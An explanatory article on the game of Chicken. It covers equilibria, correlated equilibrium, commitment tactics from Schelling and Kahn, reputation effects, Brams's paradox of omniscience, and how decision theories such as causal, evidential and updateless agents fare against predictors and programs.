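# Commitment and exploitation in the game of Chicken between decision-theoretic agents

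## What is the game of Chicken, and what kinds of agents play it here?

Chicken is a game for two players in which each does best by holding firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. In the usual story, two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver is the "chicken" and the other wins. If both go straight, they crash. Biologists call the game Hawk–Dove and use it for animals that contest food or territory. Political scientists have used it to describe nuclear brinkmanship.

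Textbooks mostly treat the drivers as strangers who choose at the same moment and cannot observe each other's reasoning. Decision theorists and computer scientists have since studied other kinds of players. Some can commit to a move beforehand or simulate the opponent before moving, and some are computer programs whose source code the opponent can read. These players often differ in ability, and it is far from obvious that the more capable one wins.

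### The payoff table

The numbers below measure how much each player wants each outcome. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The order of the four payoffs makes this a game of Chicken. Georgiou (2015), in *Elements of Game Theory*, writes T for the payoff of going straight against a player who swerves, R for both swerving, S for swerving alone and P for the crash. Any symmetric table with T > R > S > P is Chicken, and here the order is 4 > 3 > 1 > 0. One player exploits the other when it makes the other swerve and so gets more than 3, the payoff of mutual swerving.

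Swapping the last two payoffs turns the game into the Prisoner's Dilemma (T > R > P > S), in which two suspects can each stay silent or accuse the other. Staying silent while the other accuses is the worst outcome, and accusing is better whatever the other does, so a player doesn't need to predict the other's choice. In Chicken, the best action depends on what the opponent does. Going straight yields 4 rather than 3 if the other driver swerves, but 0 rather than 1 if the other driver also goes straight. A player can therefore hardly choose without predicting the opponent's action, and has every reason to try to influence the opponent's prediction in turn.

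A player who cannot predict the opponent's move can still compare the worst case of each option. Swerving guarantees a payoff of at least 1, while going straight guarantees nothing, so swerving is the cautious choice. Georgiou points out that a player cannot escape an insistent adversary by declining to play, because declining amounts to swerving.

### Three equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Chicken has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither player randomises. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The first would fall from 4 to 3 by swerving, and the second would fall from 1 to 0 by going straight. The other two cells of the table are not equilibria. If both drivers swerve, either could move from 3 to 4 by going straight, and if both go straight, either could move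 from 0 to 1 by swerving. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which it goes straight, but the payoffs are symmetric, so the table gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other. Something outside the table usually breaks the tie, such as a driver throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

The third equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each player chooses its action at random. If the opponent swerves with probability *p*, swerving gives an expected payoff of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, and going straight gives 4*p*. A player will randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at *p* = 1/2. Since the game is symmetric, each player swerves half the time and has an expected payoff of 2. All four outcomes are equally likely, so the drivers crash in a quarter of their meetings. Both would do better if they always swerved, for a payoff of 3 each, but a player who expects the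 other to swerve can get 4 by going straight.

The mixed equilibrium depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If a crash gave each driver −8 instead of 0, each would swerve nine times in ten and expect a payoff of 2.8, and they would crash in one meeting out of a hundred. A worse crash raises both drivers' expected payoffs in this equilibrium, because a smaller risk of crashing is enough to make going straight no better than swerving.

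It is less clear why anyone should expect an equilibrium at all. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, observed that each player has reason to play its part in an equilibrium only if it believes the other will do the same. He called this argument circular and found it particularly perplexing in games with several equilibria, which include Chicken.

### What a shared signal adds

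Drivers at a real crossroads usually follow a traffic light rather than choose at random. Ozdaglar and Davé (2005), in *The Existence of the Nash Equilibrium*, present Chicken as a crossroads game with the actions "stop" and "go", and *Solution concepts* (2026), a set of university course slides, adds a fair traffic light. With the payoffs in the table above, the light picks one of the two pure equilibria with equal probability, and each driver sees which. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red, and gets 4 by going or 3 by stopping. A driver who sees red gets 1 by stopping or 0 by going. Neither gains by disobeying, so they never crash, and each has an expected payoff of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

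A mediator can do better than the light by telling each player less. The mediator draws one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player only their own move. If both obey, each has an expected payoff of (3 + 4 + 1)/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67.

Neither player can gain by disobeying the mediator if the other obeys. A player who hears "go straight" can infer that the other has heard "swerve", since the mediator never recommends a crash, so going straight gives 4 and swerving gives 3. For a player who hears "swerve", the other is equally likely to swerve or to go straight. Obeying then gives an expected payoff of (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and disobeying gives (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so the player is indifferent.

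If the mediator recommended mutual swerving with a probability *q* above 1/3 and split the rest evenly between the other two outcomes, a player told to swerve would no longer be indifferent. The other player would be more likely to be swerving too, so going straight would pay more. A mediator can therefore secure at most 8/3 for both players alike. In Aumann's version of the example, the payoffs are 6 each for mutual swerving, 7 and 2 when one player yields, and 0 for a crash. The same three-way draw then gives each player 5, compared with 4⅔ in the mixed equilibrium, and a player told to swerve does strictly better by obeying.

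Aumann called such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Chance picks a combination of actions, each player learns only its own part, and no player can gain by deviating as long as the others keep to their parts. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and so is every lottery over Nash equilibria, such as the traffic light. The mediator's scheme does better than any such lottery, because its two payoffs add up to 16/3, while those in a Nash equilibrium of this table never add up to more than 5. This higher total depends on neither driver knowing what the other was told. A driver who knew that both had been told to swerve would go straight and get 4.

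Aumann also showed that if players start from the same probabilities over all possible states of the world, and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff given its information, then the pattern of their actions must be a correlated equilibrium. The players don't need to randomise, because each picks a definite action and the probabilities describe only the other players' uncertainty. The result therefore suits deterministic programs, but it depends on the shared starting probabilities, which two very different agents may not have. It also doesn't determine who wins in Chicken, since "Row always wins" and "Column always wins" are both correlated equilibria.

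### The demand game

In a close relative of Chicken, two players each demand a share of a sum of money. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a version from a programmer, Slepnev. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. For example, if the players write 4 and 3, they get $4 and $3, and the remaining $3 goes unclaimed. If both write 6, they get nothing.

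Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium, since asking for more would destroy the deal and asking for less would give money away. There are eleven such pairs, from 0 and 10 to 10 and 0. In a twelfth equilibrium, both players demand 10 and get nothing, because neither can earn anything against a demand of 10. One of the twelve is an even split, whereas in Chicken the only stable outcomes without randomising leave one player ahead. But players won't necessarily split evenly. A player who expects the other to settle for 1 will ask for 9, as a human does in a well-known puzzle about an opponent who is better at predicting.

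Limiting both players to demands of 1 or 9 turns the game into something very like Chicken:

| | Column demands 1 | Column demands 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row demands 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 9 |
| **Row demands 9** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

Demanding 9 corresponds to going straight, and demanding 1 to swerving. Unlike in the driving game, R and S are equal. A player who yields gets 1 dollar whatever the other does, whereas a driver who swerves would much rather the other swerved too. This makes mutual yielding less valuable and standing firm more tempting. In the mixed equilibrium, demanding 9 must earn 1 dollar on average, so each player yields with probability 1/9. Both players then demand 9, and the deal fails, in 64 of 81 meetings, or almost four in five.

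### Decision theories, and players that are programs

Equilibrium analysis describes pairs of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. A decision theory is a rule a single agent uses to rank its options, and different theories rank them differently when the opponent can predict the agent or resembles it. Soares and Fallenstein describe the three theories most relevant here.

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause. For each action, the agent supposes that it takes that action, holds fixed everything the action does not cause, and calculates the expected payoff.

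Evidential decision theory ranks each action by the payoff the agent should expect given that it takes that action. The action can count as evidence about things it does not cause, such as the choice of a similar player.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, ranks policies, which are rules that assign an action to every possible observation. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned what it now knows, even when that knowledge makes another action look better. It also treats its choice as the output of an algorithm, so every copy or simulation of that algorithm makes the same choice.

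These agents reason differently when the opponent is an exact copy. An evidential or updateless agent reasons that both will act alike, so it can get only 3 by swerving or 0 by going straight, and it swerves. A causal agent treats the copy's action as unaffected by its own, and goes straight if it thinks the copy is more than 50 per cent likely to swerve. But the agent can predict the copy from its own inclination. If it is inclined to swerve, it expects the copy to swerve too, so going straight looks better. If it is inclined to go straight, swerving looks better. It can settle only at even odds, where its expected payoff is 2. Soares and Fallenstein report that many decision theorists defend the causal answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does. That defence doesn't apply to Chicken, where the better action depends on what the opponent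 does.

A blackmail case from the same paper shows more clearly what the updateless agent gains by ignoring an observation. A researcher who can predict an agent perfectly may release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. A causal agent that finds the virus already released pays, since $100 million is the smaller loss. An updateless agent compares the policies of paying and refusing from the start, sees that refusing would prevent the release, and refuses. Soares and Fallenstein favour this approach but concede that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of its second ingredient, which is what would follow if an algorithm produced an output that it does not actually produce.

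Many of the players in this literature are programs. A player's source code determines what it does with every input, so an opponent who has the code can run it or try to prove theorems about it. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) writes a whole world as a short program (UDT stands for updateless decision theory). His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, holding a thousand dollars, untouched. The world program calls the agent's program twice, once to fill the closed box and once to see what the agent takes. Both calls run the same code, so the prediction always matches the action. The agent can read the world's code and its own, and it chooses by looking for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff", which makes it a proof-based agent. Writing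 about such agents also uses the phrase "playing chicken with the universe", which is unrelated to the game of Chicken. It means that if an agent finds a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once.

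## How does a commitment decide who gives way?

The payoffs in Chicken don't determine which driver yields. One way to win is to become unable to swerve and let the other driver see it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that many negotiations depend on tactics like this, whose essence is a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which applied the same idea to nuclear deterrence. A country can make a threat more credible by stretching a "trip wire" across the enemy's path, or by staking its national honour on carrying the threat out.

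Schelling's own driving example is two dynamite trucks that meet where there is room for only one. The steering wheel example comes from another nuclear strategist, Herman Kahn, in *On Escalation* (1965). Kahn called escalation a "competition in risk-taking", and a review in The New York Review of Books likened it to the adolescent game of Chicken. Kahn's skilful driver arrives drunk, wears very dark glasses and throws the wheel out of the window at high speed. Kahn added that the tactic fails if the opponent isn't watching or has had the same idea.

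A payoff table leaves out the features that make such a trick work. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that reducing a game to a table tends to obscure questions of timing and information, which Schelling thought could be crucial. Harsanyi and Selten, who extended Nash's theory of equilibrium, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments.

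### One driver commits

Suppose Row removes its steering wheel before the race, and Column watches. Column can now get 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, so it swerves, and Row gets 4. If neither driver could commit and both randomised, each would expect 2, so the commitment leaves Row 2 better off and Column 1 worse off. If Row had instead committed to swerving, Column would have gone straight and Row would have got 1.

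Announcing "I will go straight" has much less effect than removing the steering wheel. Row wants Column to swerve whatever Row itself does, because Row then gets 4 rather than 0 if it goes straight, and 3 rather than 1 if it swerves. Row would therefore make the same announcement whether or not it planned to go straight, so Column learns nothing from it. Removing the wheel, by contrast, changes what Row can do.

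A large enough penalty for giving way commits a player as effectively as removing the steering wheel. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so wouldn't believe a refusal to pay more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $17,000 would now cost them $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. The seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

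In Chicken, a fine of more than 1 on swerving makes a driver go straight whatever the opponent does. If the opponent goes straight, swerving would leave the driver with less than 0, the payoff of a crash. If the opponent understands this and swerves, the driver never pays the fine.

### What makes a commitment fail

A commitment must be irrevocable. If Row can put the wheel back, Column can hold firm until Row does so, leaving Row with 1 and Column with 4. Contracts can be revoked more often than one might expect. In Schelling's example, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise. The third party collects nothing at that price, so it does better to take the seller's money. Schelling suggests that a buyer could make the bet with many people, so that negotiating with all of them would cost too much.

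The other player must also observe the commitment. A Column that doesn't know about the missing wheel has no reason to change its behaviour. If Column swerves half the time, Row gets 4 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 2, the same as it would have expected without committing. Column's average falls from 2 to 1/2, and the drivers crash in half of their meetings instead of a quarter. If Column was counting on Row to swerve, they crash every time. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but delays the announcement by a few days, so the machine deters nobody.

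Finally, a commitment has to reach the other player before that player commits. If Column has already thrown away its own wheel, Row can get 1 by swerving, and would crash if it threw away its wheel too. Committing earlier doesn't help if the other player commits before finding out. Schelling describes two people who bargain by letter, where each offer binds its sender once signed, but the other person doesn't know about it until it arrives. If one of them signs an offer while an incompatible one from the other is already in the post, there is no sale.

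A player who cannot receive messages can therefore have an advantage. If Column knows that Row will not see its commitment, Column cannot deter Row by committing, and only Column's own restraint can prevent a crash. Schelling adds that a player who cannot communicate may also gain by pretending not to know that it cannot. The other player may then hold back from committing, for fear that the first has already committed without realising that the news would not get through.

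### Who is able to commit?

Schelling argued that intelligence, wealth and military strength do not always help in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one. A man who threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to succeed if his eyes are bloodshot. A threat of mutual destruction also cannot deter an opponent who cannot understand it.

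The outcome in these cases depends on who can commit and who can make it known. Schelling imagines a society where members of a cult can never break a promise sealed with "cross my heart". If everyone knows who belongs, only members can make an offer that others will believe is final.

Real institutions can produce a similar difference. Union leaders may stir up their members before a wage negotiation to show the employer that the members would reject a low offer even if the leaders accepted it. A government negotiating abroad may gain from a law that limits what it can concede, provided that the legislature won't meet in time to change it. Schelling supports this with plausible examples rather than tests. He conceded that an observer can seldom tell whether people use such a tactic by calculation, intuition or accident.

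### Commitments that may not hold

Column may see Row throw a steering wheel out of the window and wonder whether it was a spare. Suppose that Row really cannot swerve with probability *q*, and otherwise loses its nerve and swerves. Column's expected payoffs are:

- Swerving: *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3 = 3 − 2*q*
- Going straight: *q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × 4 = 4 − 4*q*

Swerving is better when 3 − 2*q* is greater than 4 − 4*q*, so Column should swerve only if *q* exceeds 1/2. As *q* passes 1/2, Column switches from going straight to swerving, and Row's expected payoff jumps from about 0.5 to about 3.5. Row therefore has good reason to try to raise Column's confidence, since even a slight increase can add about 3 to Row's expected payoff if it moves *q* past 1/2.

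A worse crash makes a doubtful commitment far more effective. If a crash gives each driver −10 instead of 0, Column expects 4 − 14*q* from going straight, and the threshold falls to 1/12, or about 8 per cent. Column should then swerve even if it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the wheel was a spare. But Row also loses more if it commits and Column goes straight anyway.

The calculation assumes that a Row with a working wheel always swerves. But if Row expects Column to swerve, it does better by going straight, getting 4 instead of 3. Allowing for this strengthens the result when *q* is above 1/2. Row then goes straight with probability at least *q*, so Column should still swerve, and Row wins whether or not its commitment is real. When *q* is below 1/2, Row may still win, but there is also an equilibrium in which Column goes straight and Row swerves if it can.

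### Both drivers can commit

Now suppose that both drivers have a removable wheel. Each decides whether to throw it away without knowing what the other has decided, and both see the result before the race. If both commit, they crash. If only one commits, the other swerves. If neither commits, they play the mixed equilibrium and expect 2 each. The decision to commit therefore has its own payoff table:

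| | Column commits | Column does not commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Row commits** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row does not commit** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

This is Chicken again, with a lower payoff when neither player is aggressive. If the opponent commits with probability *c*, committing gives an expected payoff of 4(1 − *c*), and not committing gives *c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × 2 = 2 − *c*. The two are equal when *c* = 2/3. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver therefore commits with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4/3, compared with 2 when neither had the option to commit.

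Crashes also become more common, rising from 25 per cent of meetings to about 47 per cent. Both drivers commit, and therefore crash, with probability 4/9. Neither commits with probability 1/9, and a quarter of those meetings also end in a crash, so the total is 4/9 + 1/36 = 17/36.

The option to commit raised Row's payoff by 2 when only Row had it, but it lowers each driver's payoff by 2/3 when both have it. Committing remains tempting because it yields 4 against a driver who has not committed, while a driver who holds back will meet a committed opponent two times in three and get only 1. Both drivers would be better off if neither could commit. Neither would want to give up the option alone, because the other driver would then always commit and leave it with 1.

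The harm is smaller when a crash is so bad that the drivers rarely risk one. With a crash payoff of −10, each commits about 10 per cent of the time. The option to commit lowers the expected payoff from 2.83 to 2.66 and raises the probability of a crash from 0.7 to 1.5 per cent. The harm is greater if the drivers would otherwise have swerved out of courtesy. With the original crash payoff of 0, the option to commit would reduce their expected payoff from 3 each to 2.

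The commitment game also has two equilibria in which one driver always commits and the other never does. These avoid crashes, but the drivers need some way to know who will commit, which is the problem they started with. Myerson suggests that shared expectations often solve it. In his example, two people each decide whether to claim a valuable asset. A person who claims it alone gains 99, two rival claimants lose 1 each, and anyone who defers gets nothing. If both accept that the asset belongs to one of them, the other defers. Without that understanding, they could end up in an equilibrium where each claims it 99 per cent of the time and expects to gain nothing.

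Schelling mentions that negotiators who commit by staking their public reputations can also agree to negotiate in secret if both sides fear a stalemate. Neither side then has an audience to commit in front of. Players that reason about each other's commitments before making their own can still end up in a commitment race. Programs that read each other's code can make conditional commitments, which a driver cannot do by throwing away the steering wheel.

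### Commitments that a player can revoke at a cost

Most commitments in ordinary bargaining can be broken, but not without consequences. A politician, for example, can abandon a public promise and accept the embarrassment. In the economist Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, bargainers who make incompatible demands may back down, but each then suffers a penalty whose size the other doesn't know. Dutta (2011) reports in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that such bargainers can fail to agree, and that when commitments are probably weak, because large penalties are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

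A simplified version of Chicken helps explain why. Suppose each driver may try to commit, each attempt succeeds with probability *b*, and both drivers can see which attempts have succeeded before they race. As before, a lone committed driver wins, and two uncommitted drivers randomise. Trying to commit is worthwhile if the other driver doesn't try. If the other driver tries, trying as well gives an expected payoff of 2 + *b* − 3*b*², while not trying gives 2 − *b*, so trying is better whenever *b* is less than 2/3.

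When commitments are unreliable, both drivers always try to make one, because the other's attempt will often fail and holding back gives up a chance to win. If commitments were perfectly reliable, one driver could hold back because it expected the other to commit. With probability *b*², both attempts succeed and the drivers crash. If *b* is 1/2, each driver's expected payoff is 1.75, and they crash in 31 per cent of their meetings overall.

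Very weak commitments can nevertheless help both drivers. If *b* is 1/6, each driver's expected payoff is slightly more than 2, and the crash rate falls to about 20 per cent. The drivers rarely both succeed in committing, and when just one does, they know who should swerve and need not gamble. Crawford's bargainers lack this benefit because neither can see how much the other would lose by backing down, so each may hold out in the hope that the other would lose little.

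Dutta examined what happens if both costs become public once the demands conflict. In Chicken, this would decide who swerves whenever one driver's cost of swerving is above 1 and the other's is zero, because only the second driver would rather swerve than crash. If both costs are above 1, the drivers will still crash, and if both are zero, they play the original game again.

### A reputation for never yielding

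A player can also gain from the mere possibility that it will never yield. Dutta (2023) treats Schelling's theory of bargaining as an alternative to two standard models. In Rubinstein's, players take turns making offers. In Abreu and Gul's reputation model, each bargainer may be an obstinate type that insists on a fixed share, and ordinary bargainers can profit by imitating that type. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, reputation effects can sharpen predictions about how bargainers divide a surplus, and "insistent" play can select one equilibrium from many.

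Economists often illustrate reputation with a chain of shops that faces one new competitor after another. The same reasoning works in Chicken if Row meets a series of opponents who all know the earlier outcomes. With probability *q*, Row is a type that never swerves. Otherwise it has the usual payoffs. In each meeting, the opponent moves first and Row responds. An opponent who swerves gets 1, because Row then goes straight. An opponent who goes straight gets 4 if Row swerves and 0 if it doesn't, so going straight is worthwhile only if Row is less than 75 per cent likely to do the same.

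In the last meeting, an ordinary Row yields to an opponent who goes straight, because it has no later opponents to deter. The last opponent therefore swerves only if it thinks Row is more than 75 per cent likely to be the unyielding type.

With two meetings left, an ordinary Row has a reason to risk a crash, because yielding would reveal that it is ordinary and the last opponent would then go straight as well. In equilibrium, an ordinary Row holds firm just often enough that a crash raises the last opponent's belief in the unyielding type to 3/4. Three quarters of the crashes must then involve the unyielding type, so the probability that Row holds firm is *q* ÷ 3/4. The first opponent swerves if that probability exceeds 3/4, so *q* need only exceed 9/16.

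Each additional meeting multiplies the threshold by 3/4. At the start of a series of ten, a *q* of about 6 per cent is enough to make the first opponent swerve. An ordinary Row can therefore win early meetings without binding itself, provided that later opponents can see what it does and think it might be the unyielding type.

Row's advantage also depends on having more future meetings at stake than its opponents do. Schelling makes a similar point about a union that negotiates with many employers while each employer deals only with that union. The union can credibly say that conceding to one employer would weaken it against the others, but the employer can't make a comparable argument. When both sides have reputations to protect, each may hold out in the hope that the other is only pretending to be obstinate. The delay then harms both, as in a long strike.

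## Why can a player who predicts the other lose to it?

A driver who throws away the steering wheel wins only if the opponent notices in time. If the opponent can foresee the driver's choice, the driver doesn't need to throw the wheel away. Suppose Column knows what Row will do before choosing its own action, and always chooses the best response. Column then swerves if Row goes straight and goes straight if Row swerves, so Row gets 4 by going straight and 1 by swerving. If Row knows how Column chooses, it goes straight, and Column gets 1 despite predicting Row perfectly.

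### The paradox of omniscience

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of his book *Superior Beings* (1983), the political scientist Steven Brams analyses this case as a game between an ordinary person and a superior being. The chapter draws on papers he published between 1980 and 1982. In the book, Brams uses game theory to ask how a being such as God would act differently from people, and whether people could tell the difference.

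The paradox depends on four assumptions. The superior being foresees the person's choice before making its own. It then chooses what it prefers, given what the person will do. The person knows about this foresight and knows the being's preferences, so the person can work out how the being will respond to each possible choice. Each of them chooses only once.

Brams stresses that the omniscient player loses only if the other player knows about its omniscience. Suppose Row knows nothing of Column's foresight and swerves half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. Column always does the opposite of what Row does, so it gets 4 half the time and 1 half the time. Its average is 2.5, compared with 2 if it had no foresight. Row's average also rises to 2.5, because the drivers never crash. If Row swerved every time, Column would always get 4. Once Row learns of Column's foresight, Column's payoff falls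 to 1, so a driver who can predict opponents perfectly has good reason to hide it.

Column foresees Row's move, so it goes straight if Row will swerve and swerves if Row will go straight. The drivers can therefore no longer both swerve or both go straight and crash. Only the two pure equilibria remain, and Row chooses between them.

There are 78 structurally different games in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams found that the paradox occurs in only six of them, including Chicken. In these games, if the person knows that the superior being can predict their choice, the person gets their best outcome and the superior being gets an inferior one. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not one of the six, because foresight does not change what either suspect should do.

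In two other games, the person can obtain only their second-best outcome, but the superior being still does worse than the person. Both would prefer a different outcome, but they cannot reach it because if the being foresaw that the person would make the move it requires, the being would do better by making a different move itself. The players cannot reach mutual swerving in Chicken for the same reason.

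Brams suggests that one might regard the superior being's loss as what it gives up in exchange for information about the future, and reports a colleague's remark that such information is valuable in itself. In a single game of Chicken, though, the superior being can use the information only to choose a reply.

### What changes if the players can move again

Brams avoids the paradox by letting the players change their minds after their first choices. In the second edition of *Superior Beings* (2007), he calls the 1983 version of this idea "embryonic" and says it became the theory of moves, a general theory he set out in a 1994 book.

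In the textbook chapter *Theory of Moves*, play begins in one cell of the payoff table. Either player may switch to its other action first, and the players then take turns deciding whether to switch. Play ends when a player declines to switch on its turn or when the players return to the starting cell. They receive only the payoffs of the final cell. Each player decides whether to make the first switch by working backwards from the end of the sequence.

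Suppose both drivers begin by swerving, and Row is thinking of going straight to get 4 instead of 3. The full sequence would be:

1. Row goes straight, so the payoffs would be 4 for Row and 1 for Column.
2. Column goes straight too, so both would get 0.
3. Row swerves, so Row would get 1 and Column 4.
4. Column swerves, and they are back where they began with 3 each.

Column would not take the fourth step, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 3. Row would take the third, because its payoff would rise from 0 to 1. Column can therefore raise its payoff from 1 to 4 by taking the second step. Row sees that going straight would eventually leave it with 1, so it keeps swerving and gets 3. Column can reason the same way about its own first move. Mutual swerving is therefore stable among players who look this far ahead, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. Brams and Donald Wittman call such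 an outcome a nonmyopic equilibrium.

These rules also take away Row's advantage over a Column that can foresee its first choice. If Row starts by going straight, Column can swerve at first and then go straight. Row must then swerve to avoid a crash, which leaves Row with 1 and Column with 4. Row could prevent this by swerving before Column switches, and then both get 3. If Row starts by swerving, Column does best to swerve too, and both again get 3, so Row no longer has any reason to start by going straight.

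The speed of the players can matter in such games, so Brams distinguishes games that give a stronger or quicker player a special advantage from those he calls fair. He also acknowledges that further moves do not always help. In six games, the superior being may have no way out even under the new rules, a problem he calls a second paradox of omniscience.

A more basic difficulty for Chicken is that the argument requires the players to go through a crash unharmed and then change their moves, which two drivers cannot do. The assumption is more reasonable for a strike, where both sides can hold firm for a few days before one gives way. Even there, Column's threat works only if Row can still back down. If Row has irrevocably committed to going straight, it cannot take the third step in the sequence, so Column gains nothing by going straight and must swerve for a payoff of 1.

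The philosopher Jeff Jordan, in *Game theory and omniscience* (2023), rejects Brams's solution. He argues that the paradox has no resolution in "normal games", which usually means games in which each player picks a strategy once. This seems right for Chicken as the payoff table describes it. Brams shows that a predictor can do better in a different game, where nobody's first choice is final, but not how a predictor that makes the best reply to a final choice could get more than 1.

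### Would greater power help?

Brams considers whether omnipotence could make up for the drawbacks of omniscience. He divides omnipotence into moving power, the ability to keep switching actions after the other player has had to stop, and staying power, the ability to delay a first choice until the other player has chosen. A third power, which he connects with immortality, comes from making threats in repeated games.

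Staying power, the ability to wait until the other driver has irrevocably chosen, would not help Column in a single round of Chicken. Column would be in the same position as if it had foreseen Row's choice, so Row would again do best by going straight. Jordan argues that divine properties other than omniscience can also put a player at a disadvantage in normal games.

Power often doesn't help in the more elaborate games either. In the closing chapter of *Superior Beings*, Brams finds that none of his three kinds of power is effective in 31 of the 57 games in which the players disagree about which outcome is best. He describes such results as conceptual guides to philosophical questions, with no empirical evidence behind them.

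A player that could change the payoffs would win more easily. If Column could make Row pay a penalty of more than 3 for going straight, Row would get less than 1 by going straight even if Column swerved, so Row would prefer to swerve. But the game would no longer be Chicken, and Column would win because it could punish Row, not because it could predict Row's move.

### The human who writes 9

A computer program with a good enough model of a person could be in the same position as Brams's superior being. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with Slepnev's demand game, in which demands that add up to more than 10 earn nothing. One player is human, and the other is an updateless agent that can fully simulate the human.

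The human doesn't really understand how the agent works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human reasons that if they write 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. So the human writes 9, and the agent predicts this, writes 1 and receives $1.

The human can safely demand at most 9, because that leaves the agent just enough to prefer giving way. If the human demanded 10, the agent would have no reason to write 0.

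Slepnev called this the "stupid winner paradox". He observed that two superintelligent players could presumably agree to take $5 each, but a human playing against one of them can demand $9. Soares and Fallenstein consider it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. They say that the human's inability to predict the agent in detail seems to give the human an "epistemic high ground" or a "first mover advantage".

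The human's argument assumes both that the agent predicts well and that it will accept $1 when the alternative is nothing. If the agent predicted the 9 perfectly but refused the $1, both players would get nothing. Writing 9 would therefore have been a mistake if the human had known that the agent would refuse.

### How accurate must the predictor be?

Foresight need not be perfect for the predictor to lose. Suppose that Column predicts Row's action correctly with probability *a*, whichever action Row chooses, and makes the best reply to its prediction. Row's expected payoffs in the standard game are:

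- Going straight: *a* × 4 + (1 − *a*) × 0 = 4*a*
- Swerving: *a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × 3 = 3 − 2*a*

Going straight is better for Row when 4*a* is greater than 3 − 2*a*, or when *a* is above 1/2. Row should therefore go straight against any predictor that is right more than half the time. If Column is right 90 per cent of the time, Row can expect 3.6 by going straight and 1.2 by swerving.

The worse the crash, the more accurate Column must be for Row to do better by going straight. If a crash gives each driver a payoff of −10, going straight gives Row an expected payoff of 4*a* − 10(1 − *a*) = 14*a* − 10. This is greater than 3 − 2*a* only if *a* exceeds 13/16 (about 81 per cent). With a crash payoff of −100, Column would have to be right more than about 97 per cent of the time.

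In the demand game, the human needs much less accuracy from the opponent. If both players consider only demands of 1 and 9, the human should write 9 as long as the agent would foresee it more than one time in nine. The forum writer Gram_Stone, in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, works through a smaller version in which the players share $3. A player can safely demand $1, or demand $2 and receive it only if the opponent foresees the demand. Demanding $2 is better if the opponent would foresee it more than 50 per cent of the time.

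These calculations assume that the predictor always trusts its prediction, which may be unwise when a crash is very costly. As with a doubtful commitment, a crash payoff of −10 means that Column should go straight only if it is more than about 92 per cent sure that Row will swerve. Suppose that Column initially considers Row's two actions equally likely and that its predictions are right 85 per cent of the time. Even when it predicts that Row will swerve, it is only 85 per cent sure, so it should swerve whatever it predicts. A Row that knows this can go straight without any risk of a crash, whereas it would run some risk if Column always trusted its predictions.

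### Stupidity, commitment and mutual prediction

Commenters on Gram_Stone's forum post gave several explanations of why the weaker player wins. One argued that stupidity can itself be an advantage. A rock on the accelerator will beat any intelligent driver at Chicken, because it will never swerve and the driver would rather swerve than crash. Another replied that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose.

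A small change to the example counts against both explanations. Suppose the steering wheel jams to one side, so that the car always swerves. The rock is as stupid as before and has as little to lose, but an opponent who knows about the fault will go straight and win. In the original example, the rock wins because its car goes straight whatever the opponent does, and the opponent knows this.

Unlike a rock, the human in the demand game chose 9 after considering how the agent would respond. The same human would have written 5 against an agent that was sure to write 5 whatever happened. The agent's way of choosing is therefore part of the reason it faces a demand for $9. A common objection is that there is no paradox, because the agent does as well as anyone could by taking the $1. That holds if the story simply stipulates that the human writes 9, since the human is then no different from a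 rock with "9" painted on it.

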